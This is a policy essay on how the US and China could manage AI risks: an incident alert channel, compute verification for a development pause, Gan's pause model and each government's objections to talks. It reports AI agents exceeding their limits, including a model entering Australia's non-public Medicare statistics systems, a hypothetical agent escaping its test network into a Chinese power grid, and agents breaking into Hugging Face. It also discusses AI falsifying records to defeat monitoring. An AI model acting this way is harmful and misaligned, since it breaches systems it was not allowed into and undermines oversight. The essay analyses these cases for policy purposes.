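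The US State Department could send and receive the messages, with technical help from CAISI, which already tests companies' models. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh chose civilian agencies because Beijing has often cut off military contacts. They would also keep the line in regular use between emergencies. Messages would be voluntary and would contain technical facts, without blame or secret intelligence.

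The State Department has run a similar office, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, since 1987. It exchanges short, formatted messages with Moscow at any hour, mostly notices that arms control treaties require. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists found the model useful but incomplete. A government knows where its own missiles are, but only companies have much of the information it would need to report about AI.

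The governments have published much less about the channel they agreed to create in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a line each side could use to warn the other quickly when its own models caused serious trouble.

| Question | IAPS proposals | The 2026 channel, as described in public |
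|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | A sudden event that needs an urgent, large-scale response | A "serious" incident, with no definition |
| Whose systems does it cover? | Any, including models that criminals steal or misuse | Each side's own models, by Bessent's account |
| Who sends and receives it? | Foreign ministries, with technical agencies | Not announced |
| What does it contain? | Technical facts, with no blame or intelligence | Not announced |
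| What happens afterwards? | Consultation and a joint review | Not announced |
| Must a government report? | No | No such duty announced |

Two scenarios from Ruhl show why the missing details matter. In the first, an American autonomous system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell its Chinese counterpart that the machine's actions are unintended. Officials should not have to choose between the AI channel and the promised military line while the machine is still moving. In the second, China learns that an AI system from a third country is buying assets on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The IAPS design would cover this case, but a channel limited to each side's own models would not, although Beijing could understandably use it anyway.

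Neither government can report an accident it has not heard about. EconoTimes reported that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to a November report by Information Age. If a company took that long to tell Washington about a breach in China, Washington could not warn Beijing for three months, however well staffed the alert line was.

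### Working through one alert

Suppose an American company is testing agents that look for software flaws, and one leaves the test network and enters the control system of an electricity company in southern China. Under the IAPS design, the alert might go as follows.

After 40 minutes, the company's engineers notice, stop the agent and call CAISI. The staff there decide that the event qualifies because, although the power is still on, the agent reached systems that could shut it off, and copies of it may be running elsewhere.

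An hour later, the State Department sends a written message listing the time the agent got out, the internet addresses it used, the machines it is known to have entered and the task it was working on. The department adds that the company has stopped the agent but can't yet rule out copies, and names an engineer whom Chinese specialists can contact. It makes no promises about compensation and does not ask Beijing to accept that the break-in was an accident.

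A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt. Ruhl has proposed that a text line allow this without a formal reply, so that a junior official could acknowledge a message without committing the leadership to anything. The Cyberspace Administration forwards the addresses to the electricity company, which disconnects the affected machines and checks its records. If Chinese specialists find traces of the agent elsewhere, they send those addresses back. Weeks later, the two sides meet to compare what each knew and when.

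The message can't prove that the break-in was an accident. But without a warning, the electricity company might have discovered what looked like American preparations to cut the power. With the warning, its engineers could check the details against their own records. Washington would also have given up its access to those machines, which it would be reluctant to do if it had planned the break-in.

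The hardest decision is whether to describe the flaw the agent used. The electricity company needs to know about it to keep other intruders out. But if the flaw is new, Washington would be giving Beijing a way into every system that has it, including American ones. American officials could tell the software's maker first and ask for a quick repair, but Chinese systems would stay vulnerable until the repair was ready. The two sides would do better to settle this in advance than during an emergency.

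The alert also depends on the Chinese side acting quickly. A receipt within five minutes is of little use if the duty officer needs approval from the top before forwarding the addresses. Elmgren and Koh preferred the Cyberspace Administration partly because they thought it could get a message to technical staff without first sending it up the political hierarchy. Nothing in the history of the defence line shows that Beijing would allow this.

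Some AI accidents would not produce an alert, because nobody would recognise them in time. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept the ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The report was false. An analyst at Special Operations Command had used a large language model to write it, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026).

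The officers planning the interception thought they had evidence of smuggling, so they had no AI incident to report. They could have asked Beijing what was on the ship, but if they believed their intelligence, they would have expected Beijing to deny the smuggling. Checking the report inside the US military was a better safeguard than any line to Beijing. A line could still have helped if American forces had boarded the ship and then discovered the mistake.

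### A breakthrough is not an incident

If a company builds a model that works as intended and makes its research several times faster, no definition of an AI accident would cover it, because nothing has gone wrong. So the leader would have no duty to tell the follower, even if the news mattered far more to the follower than news of a break-in at a power company.

This gap helps make the channel acceptable. Elmgren and Koh wanted it to give neither side an advantage, and a duty to report successes would mostly burden the side that is ahead. The US also kept its proposal narrow. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips. The wider dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

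Ruhl suggested going further. In 1971, Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents and some planned missile launches. An AI agreement could likewise require notice of major training runs or new military systems that use AI. This would give a follower some warning of a possible breakthrough.

But a missile launch is easier to announce than a training run. The other side would probably detect the missile anyway, so a country loses little by announcing it and avoids a dangerous misunderstanding. A rival may not know about a training run unless someone mentions it. The notice would also be hard to interpret, since a very large run can produce a disappointing model, and a new method can produce a breakthrough with modest compute. When Ruhl made his suggestion in 2024, an order required American companies to tell their own government about their largest runs. Trump revoked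 that order in January 2025, and Al-Sayed described a mostly voluntary system in its place.

An incident channel can still reduce some of the danger from a breakthrough. A new system may have accidents, especially if its developers are in a hurry, and the follower is most likely to mistake one for an attack when it already fears the leader's new capability. Al-Sayed warned that an AI agent might break into communications that an adversary uses for both conventional and nuclear forces. A prompt explanation would help a great deal after such an incident, even if the follower only half believed it.

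The follower could also use the line to ask about a rumour. The leader's staff on the line would have no authority to discuss an unreleased model, but they could pass the question to someone who did. If officials from the two sides already exchanged testing methods, they could ask a precise question, such as whether the model can complete a certain kind of attack without human help. The leader could still refuse to answer, or lie.

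Accidents involving the most advanced systems are also the ones the leading country has most reason to hide. An alert that an agent had got through a well-defended Chinese network would show Beijing that such an agent existed and roughly what it could do. The sender would have to weigh the risk that Beijing would mistake an unreported accident for an attack against the risk that the alert would prompt Beijing to speed up its own programme. Since reporting is voluntary, an absence of alerts would be no evidence that the leading country had made no breakthrough, or even that its systems had caused no accidents.

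## Could a call lead to an agreement to slow down?

An incident channel does not limit what either country builds. A government that fears the breakthrough itself, not only accidents, would have to ask its rival to stop or slow down and to let inspectors confirm that it has.

The two governments would give up different things. The leader would hold back a system that it has or could soon have, and lose some of its advantage. The follower would give up the chance to catch up while the leader pauses, and under most proposals would also have to open its data centres. Each would want to know that the other was not training stronger models at a hidden site, or finding ways to get the same results with fewer chips.

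Most proposals limit compute because the chips that provide it fill large data centres, which inspectors can monitor more easily than data or algorithms. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the amount of compute that developers use to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months for a decade.

### Three designs for a deal

The strictest design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of November 2025. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote it to halt progress toward superintelligence, for decades if necessary, because they think nobody knows how to control such a system.

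Plan A, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, is a year-by-year story about how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, July 2026). The group called it "a recommendation, not a prediction" when announcing *AI 2040*. In the plan, the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

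*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the third design in only a paragraph, as one of several imagined futures in which countries might need verification.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | One-sided deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training run above 10²⁴ operations, and no research toward superintelligence | A ceiling on capability that rises at the same rate for both, then a pause | American development must move slowly, with no number given |
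| Who checks | Each side checks the other, with help from a joint technical body | Each side checks the other | Mostly China checks the United States |
| What the follower gains | An end to the American lead, and a veto equal to Washington's | A tie in a race it was losing, and access to published research | Older American models, or a share of the economic gains |
| After a breach | Diplomacy and sanctions, then action to disrupt the programme | Destruction of the data centres built since the deal | Not specified |

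An operation is one step of arithmetic, and 10²⁴ is a trillion trillion. Training DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on R1's scale. Any training run above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring.

Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to connect more computing power than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a type of Nvidia chip), which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at top speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned amount of computation but only about a week to pass the lower threshold, so the limit on clusters mainly helps enforce the ban.

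Limits on compute would weaken every year, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. After two years, a legal training run could produce a model that would take nine times as many operations today. The draft therefore also bans some research. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, which may be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban would still be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, since people can work on algorithms almost anywhere. The MIRI team accepted that the political will for such an agreement did not exist, and that the agreement could leak sensitive information and help authoritarian governments.

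Under Plan A, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records and the heavy power use of large data centres. They would then move the chips to licensed sites where each side's auditors could check the other's work. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, gives the group's estimate that this would account for 98.5 percent of chips. The group calculated that a secret project using the remaining chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

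Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, explained the unusual response to a breach in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The world would keep adding compute during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the countries would race with perhaps 10 or even 100 times as much. To prevent this, each government could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Or each could build its new data centres in a third country, where its rival could destroy them without starting a war. American centres might go in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. Critics and supporters have called this "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase that appears in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

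The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objected that the plan was only half a deal because it had no procedure for making decisions. The governments would know what was in each other's data centres but not how to settle a disagreement about when to raise the ceiling. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thought the plan assumed each country would gain the other's strengths, with Washington suddenly able to command its companies as Beijing does and Chinese institutions as easy to audit as American ones. *AI 2040* itself put the chance of something like its plan happening at only 5 to 20 percent.

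They expect China to agree mostly because it is behind. In a reply to the critical post, one of them conceded that this argument would be much weaker if China caught up or did not realise that a few months' gap could be fatal. The United States might then be keener on a deal. A breakthrough could therefore make the follower more interested in an agreement and the leader less so.

In Scher and Thiergart's story, an American company builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work, while the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to reach superintelligence and threatens war. To avoid war, Washington lets Chinese inspectors check that American development is moving slowly. The monitoring is mostly one-sided because China has few chips to monitor. If the inspectors found cheating, Beijing would presumably repeat its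 threat.

Of the three designs, this is the closest to what a follower might ask for after a breakthrough. It would ease the commitment problem, because the follower could learn that the leader was breaking its promise while there was still time to respond. But the leader would slow down while its rival was free to catch up, and an American president would find that hard to accept with China only four to nine months behind. Kokotajlo responds that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing down America would also slow China.

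### Finding the chips and checking what they do

The simplest check, which requires no new technology, is for inspectors to visit the declared data centres, count the chips, and leave cameras so that nobody can move chips unnoticed. Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. A quick answer shows that the chip is near the server, but a country that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers.

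Undeclared sites are harder to find. According to Scher and Thiergart, a site with 5,000 H100s uses about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. Twenty such sites could work together on one large training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore thought tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for secret buildings, since fewer than 20 plants can make the chips. Plan A's figure of 98.5 percent also depends on good records of where past chips went.

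Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether the chips are training a new model or only running an old one. The data centre could keep a log of everything its chips do, and inspectors could pick entries at random and rerun the work to see whether the results match. If 1 percent of the entries are false, checking 300 gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But the computers that rerun the work must be ones that both sides trust not to leak secrets or give false results, and no such computers existed in 2024.

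*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a newer design that does not require chips that both sides trust. Devices on the network cables record the traffic, and the data centre commits to its records before anyone chooses which parts to check. Inspectors then repeat the selected work on computers with no outside connection.

Another option is to let the data centre use its chips but make them bad at training. Inspectors could group 128 chips with fast connections to each other and only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's written answers, but not the huge amounts of data that groups of chips exchange when training a model together. Engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. A more ambitious version puts a second processor beside each chip, in a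 case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one type in less than two years.

A 2024 review concluded that most of the verification methods it covered needed years of research. Engineers have since begun to test some of them on a small scale. Amodo, which builds verification equipment, is preparing a trial on one rack of Nvidia chips, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing several methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them, and it publishes both failures and successes. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended building a whole data centre that outsiders can verify. Alexander estimated that the equipment for Plan A was one or two years away. Installing it in both countries would take longer, and neither government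 has agreed to start.

Physical access can replace some of the missing technology. If governments needed an agreement soon, they could send inspectors to sit in each other's data centres and read the code. But the inspectors would then learn far more than whether the other side was complying.

### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Countries have rarely agreed to limit their weapons, even though an arms race wastes money on both sides. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, considered this incomplete, because a country can prove that it is not cheating by letting its rival inspect it. They argued that countries often refuse inspections because the rival would learn too much.

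In their model, one country might build weapons and the other might monitor it. As in Fearon's example, a deal leaves both better off than a conflict would. The first country keeps its promise if cheating is likely enough to be caught and it would lose enough as a result. More intrusive inspections make cheating easier to catch, but they also show the second country where the first one is weak. If they reveal enough, the second country does better by using what it has learned to attack or to demand more. No deal is possible if reassuring the second country takes more intrusive inspections than the first can safely allow.

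Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War even though it had nothing to hide by then, because it believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never fully reassured other countries, and their remaining doubts contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted thorough inspections because they might reveal how weak its forces were. Countries did limit large warships, because spies could count those without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 percent of all arming worldwide over two centuries.

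*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the trade-off between verification and secrecy among the main challenges for AI agreements. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. An inspector who can tell the difference might also learn how the model works, how to steal its weights, or what the armed forces use it for. The country that is ahead has more of these secrets to lose, so it has reason to resist the inspections that a worried rival would want most.

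The newer methods try to reveal only whether a country is complying. If they work, the trade-off could be milder for AI than it was for most weapons, because a limit on connections or a sealed test would tell inspectors little about the model. Plan A does the opposite for research. It makes companies publish their methods but keeps customers' data private. Inspectors would then have fewer secrets to steal, because the leader's companies would already have published many of them. The rival would also be able to disable the leader's new data centres, and might be tempted to do so in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

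### How long a pause could last

Gan, an economist, modelled a voluntary pause in which both countries stop improving their AI but continue their safety research. The danger is that one of them secretly resumes and passes the other before anyone notices. Each country can check on the other, but checking is expensive and might not detect this.

The follower in the main example is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. This is because it gets 81 percent of its early progress from the leader, by learning from or copying what the leader has done. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the catch-up time is

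T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is how much copying contributes at the start compared with the follower's own research. If δ is 13.2 percent and u is 3.9, the follower needs 12 months.

During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumed that compute doubles every six months and research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later therefore needs less time to catch up, even though the visible gap has not changed. If the leader can restart at once, it has that same amount of time to respond.

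To work out whether the countries would keep the agreement, Gan gave each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

A cheater that is caught in time faces a race and gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of being caught is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. This is no better than keeping the agreement when q is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. With a 12-month window, inspectors have a year to reach a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater. A shorter window means they must find evidence faster, which costs more.

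In Gan's model, each country's payoff from pausing together is 1.5 higher than from racing, so neither would spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumed, this buys enough monitoring to deter cheating only if inspectors have at least 6.89 months to find it, which he called the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

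| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Value of pausing, minus monitoring | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the terms of the deal. For example, if the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader and lets inspectors confirm it, the pause becomes safer. That makes it more valuable to both countries, which justifies spending more on monitoring.

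| Change to the main example | Critical window, in months | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never begins |

If monitoring costs half as much, the calculation stops applying after month 31.8, because too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a cheating follower to catch up. The agreement doesn't collapse at that point. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is already longer than the 12 months available on the first day.

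Gan chose most of the numbers behind these dates, so they are not forecasts. The four values come from assuming that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over AI another 4, that each has an even chance of control in a race, and that racing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. They also depend on an assumed risk of catastrophe of 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. Gan said that no evidence guided the values of survival and control. The price of monitoring and the 12 months the follower has to answer a secret advance by the leader are also illustrative. The six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgment. The more general result that growing compute shortens the time to respond does not depend on these exact figures.

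Under Gan's assumptions about how a country weighs the odds, monitoring good enough to deter cheating would still let a cheater succeed about 68 percent of the time. A government that feared losing its independence might want much better odds. Gan also counts only the resources spent on monitoring as a cost, leaving out the harm from exposed secrets that Coe and Vaynman raise. If that harm were as large as the cost of the inspections, the agreement in the main example could not begin.

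The follower in the example is also weaker than China probably is. Its own research proceeds as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. If it instead got 41 percent of its early progress from copying, it would catch up in 7.6 months, and cooperation would last only until month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could begin unless monitoring became cheaper.

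Greater fear of AI does not always make an agreement easier to keep. In Gan's simulation of AI development, racing leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time, twice the risk he assumed when modeling the agreement. If governments believed the higher figure, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than resume racing. The follower would know this and have little reason to fear being caught. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the leader's threat to resume it to be believable, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

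In the same simulation, a 24-month pause by both countries cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. But this holds only if the first country to finish developing its AI can also remove the danger from the other's. If it can't, the risk after the pause is still 79 percent, because the other country's less careful programme continues.

### A deal struck in haste

If Washington and Beijing agreed to pause within weeks of a breakthrough, before they had any special equipment for verification, they would have to rely on cameras, interviews, spies and whatever code each side let the other read. They would have only these methods during the early months, when a pause is easiest to sustain. In Gan's main example, the follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 8.6 by the time inspectors could use the equipment if it took one year to develop, or to 5.7 if it took two.

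The leader also needs to be able to restart quickly. If it takes one month to restart its programme after discovering a breach, cooperation lasts until month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. If it takes two months, cooperation lasts until month 10.9. If a hurried agreement didn't settle what counts as proof, the two governments could easily argue about it for two months.

The breakthrough itself may make verification less reliable. Scher and Thiergart noted that experts on data centre security had treated an operation by about 1,000 skilled people as the most serious threat. A country with AI systems as good as human experts might use 100,000 of them to look for ways to falsify records or break into the monitoring equipment. The other side could not quickly replace hardware that turned out to be insecure. AI could also help the inspectors, but the leading country would have better AI.

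A short pause would avoid some of these problems. If the leader restarted after six months, a follower that cheated from the first day would still be behind, since it needs 12 months to catch up in Gan's main example. The leader could therefore accept such a pause without being sure it would detect a secret programme. The follower would have less protection, because the leader could secretly use the six months to get further ahead. Most of the inspectors would need to be in the leader's data centres, as in the one-sided deal, and the leader would have to decide how much to let them see.

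A longer pause would need some way to stop new chips from shortening the time other countries have to respond to a secret programme. Plan A would destroy the new data centres if the deal broke down. Article VII of a draft treaty related to *If Anyone Builds It* considers ending chip production or destroying existing chips, which would give countries more time to respond. After a breakthrough, a simpler option would be for both sides to promise not to switch on any new AI data centres until the inspection equipment was working. Satellites could check at least part of that promise, but not whether a country had hidden chips at many small sites.

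## Why do governments decline to call, or to answer?

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments both turned down a slowdown before either had publicly offered one to the other. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because he was sure China would refuse. Within a week, Beijing had dismissed American calls to slow down, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Some of their reasons apply only to a deal to limit AI development, but others would also discourage an official from asking a simple question.

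### American objections

President Donald Trump opposes anything that might cause the United States to lose its lead. On September 26, the day after the White House announced the AI dialogue, he said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said he would "rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", and compared warnings about AI to what he called "hoaxes", such as global warming, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

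Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that worrying about safety has an effect on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If so, worrying about safety might even help the United States. His argument works better for modest safety rules than for a long pause, which would set American companies back much more. But a mutual pause would also slow China, and talking does not slow either country.

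Trump's own position has also changed. In September he said America's guardrail was its Justice Department. On November 20, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said the two of them "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (quoted by the blogger jacquesthibs, 2026, in *Trump on superintelligence*). He may have meant very little by it, but his dislike of rules has not stopped him from talking to Xi.

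American security agencies worry about what a conversation would reveal. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order under which the agencies test how well advanced models can hack. They keep the test and its thresholds classified because publishing them could expose American cyber operations, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). An official who told Beijing that a model had crossed a threshold would reveal some of that classified information. Asking Beijing about a hidden Chinese system could be even riskier, because the question might expose a spy or an intercepted message.

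The caller can limit this risk by starting from a press report and asking about a general type of capability. Beijing may also know a lot already. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI lab. That claim supports the report's case for tighter security, and outsiders can't easily check it. But if it is true, silence protects less than officials think. Beijing still might not learn from stolen files what Washington plans to do with a model. Stalin knew the design of the atomic bomb and still seems to have been surprised by Hiroshima. An American official could explain those plans without giving any technical details.

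A rival might also use talks to gain time. The American lead is only four to nine months, so China could catch up while its diplomats argued over an agenda. But Washington could keep developing AI during the talks, set a date for an answer, and share nothing until then. China has a similar reason to worry, because the United States could keep talking while its companies moved further ahead.

Asking may also look weak. In July 2026, for example, Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted an AI dialogue because it was afraid of falling behind. An American president can reduce the embarrassment by raising the subject at a summit that is already scheduled. A standing channel would also help, because a question that officials ask every month doesn't look like panic. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, argued that neither country should race ahead without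 engaging the other. He was President Biden's national security adviser, so he was partly defending his own policy.

The last American objection is that China may not keep its word. Asia Society mentioned recent revelations of Chinese hacking of American infrastructure and copying of American models, and older complaints about the theft of commercial secrets. In 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that their governments would not steal such secrets by hacking, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

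A government that cannot verify a rival's pause has good reason not to rely on it. That is a weaker reason to avoid all contact, since the recipient of an accident alert can check the details against its own records. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) reports that RAND, an American research organisation, has recommended spending money now on technology to verify possible agreements. Washington could then decide later whether it wants an agreement.

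### Chinese objections

The main suspicion in Beijing is that safety talks are another way to hold China back. Many Chinese policy analysts doubt that a country can tighten chip controls, call China its rival and still offer cooperation in good faith, according to Geopolitechs. Some also think that if Americans were really frightened, they would regulate their own companies first. In a state media article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Chinese experts blamed Washington for treating AI as a contest with one winner.

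American experts in the unofficial dialogue reply that the United States does regulate AI, through state laws such as California's SB 53 and existing consumer protection rules. They add that a catastrophe starting in America would soon reach China, so cooperation would not be a concession. This is a good argument that the danger is shared, but it doesn't show that Washington's motives are innocent. A joint slowdown that left the United States permanently ahead would contain China even if that wasn't the intent.

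Beijing could instead judge each proposal by what it would restrict. An alert line restricts neither country's development. An article in China-US Focus acknowledged a common Chinese view that cooperating on sensitive technology amid deep distrust brings more risk than benefit, but argued that limited cooperation on AI needs only a shared understanding of the danger. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

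Some Chinese experts fear that joint testing would let Americans spy on Chinese AI companies and government data. That April, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed espionage and the great-power technology contest among six threats to China, according to Trivium China (2026). Geopolitechs expects China to refuse any test that requires access to a model's weights, code or training data, but promises are hard to enforce if nobody can check whether they are kept.

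Washington has the same fear. Asia Society pointed out that when Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, Americans may hear a request for their technology. The exchange of test methods that Bessent expects would not require such access. Americans in the unofficial dialogue suggested starting with biological risks and the permissions companies give to AI agents. China would also lose little by discussing tests of its open-weight models, which American agencies can already download and examine, though its unreleased models and training data would still need protection.

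An agreement with the United States could also hurt China's standing with developing countries. Beijing presents itself as their representative and prefers to work through the United Nations and the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Some Chinese analysts worry that a "G2", in which Washington and Beijing set the rules for everyone, would make that role harder to keep.

Beijing has not ruled out talks despite this worry. In May, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China and the United States, as leading AI powers, needed to work together (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Beijing Review (2026), a state-run weekly, recommended regular talks on AI safety between the two countries as well as work in multilateral forums. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests is a precedent for combining the two. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it,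 then opened it for other countries to sign. Washington and Beijing could likewise share accident alerts with any country in danger, but they would find it harder to defend a limit on AI training that other countries had no part in writing.

Many Chinese observers doubt that an American promise would last. Congress or a later president might abandon the deal, and Washington might then use whatever China had disclosed as evidence that it was "non-compliant". They have some reason for doubt, since the Geneva channel did not survive the change of president in 2025. The best response is to begin with arrangements that help both sides immediately and would leave neither much worse off if they ended. The presidential hotline has lasted since 1998 under presidents of both parties, although Beijing has not always answered it. A slowdown lasting years would be much riskier for China, because it could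 not recover the lost time if Washington withdrew.

### The *Qiushi* article

On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an unusually stark warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article on the practical challenges of global AI governance, Qing (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differed from human expectations and even threaten human survival. The phrase usually means AI improving itself faster and faster, but jacquesthibs noted that some Chinese readers take the original Chinese as a looser "intelligence burst".

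The warning is a small part of a long article in which Qing also discussed faked recordings of politicians, AI attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing blamed "individual countries" for repeated export controls and for forming small clubs that bypass the United Nations. Another major theme was the weak position of developing countries. Citing the World Bank, Qing wrote that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of venture capital investment in AI.

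Qing wanted companies to have room to experiment within firm safety limits, and did not propose slowing down. Governments would build trust by working first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. That order would postpone cooperation on the danger that makes the article remarkable. But Qing also complained that countries' different rules for reporting software flaws had delayed responses to several incidents in 2026 and harmed companies in dozens of countries. An incident channel could help with that problem much sooner.

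Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Other readers may see it as the journal's own view. Earlier articles on *Qiushi*'s website do not all agree with it:

- In June, Yang Jianlei described AI as a tool without a will of its own, in Qiushi's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). He thought that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes.
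- On July 19, a commentary, Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), repeated Xi's wish for AI to run both fast and steadily, and equated stability without speed with stagnation.
- On July 24, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, treated loss of control as a real risk. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach and insisted that the answer was not to stop developing AI.

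These pieces have different authors, so they don't prove that the Party changed its mind between June and November. Official documents are better evidence of policy. A Chinese standards committee's AI safety framework of September 2025 had already covered loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers.

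Chinese leaders' more immediate fears about AI are political. Chen Yixin warned in September that hostile uses of AI could endanger China's political and ideological security, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that Beijing worries first about people using AI to tear society apart.

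Qing's article probably described a danger that Chinese policy already recognised, in stronger words than usual, without changing Beijing's position on a slowdown. Even so, a US official who called to warn Beijing about losing control of AI could now quote the Party's own journal, which would make the warning harder to dismiss as American fearmongering.

### Nobody is in charge of the subject

Even if both presidents wanted serious talks, they would have trouble deciding whom to send. Asia Society found that the people who know how to test advanced models usually lack political power, while the officials with power lack that expertise, a problem it called the "expertise-authority gap". The main responsibilities are divided as follows.

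| What the talks need | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to test models | CAISI, and the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Lab and other institutes |
| Security powers | National Security Agency (NSA) and other cyber agencies | Ministries of state security and public security, the military |
| Power over industry | Commerce Department | The state planning commission and the industry ministry |
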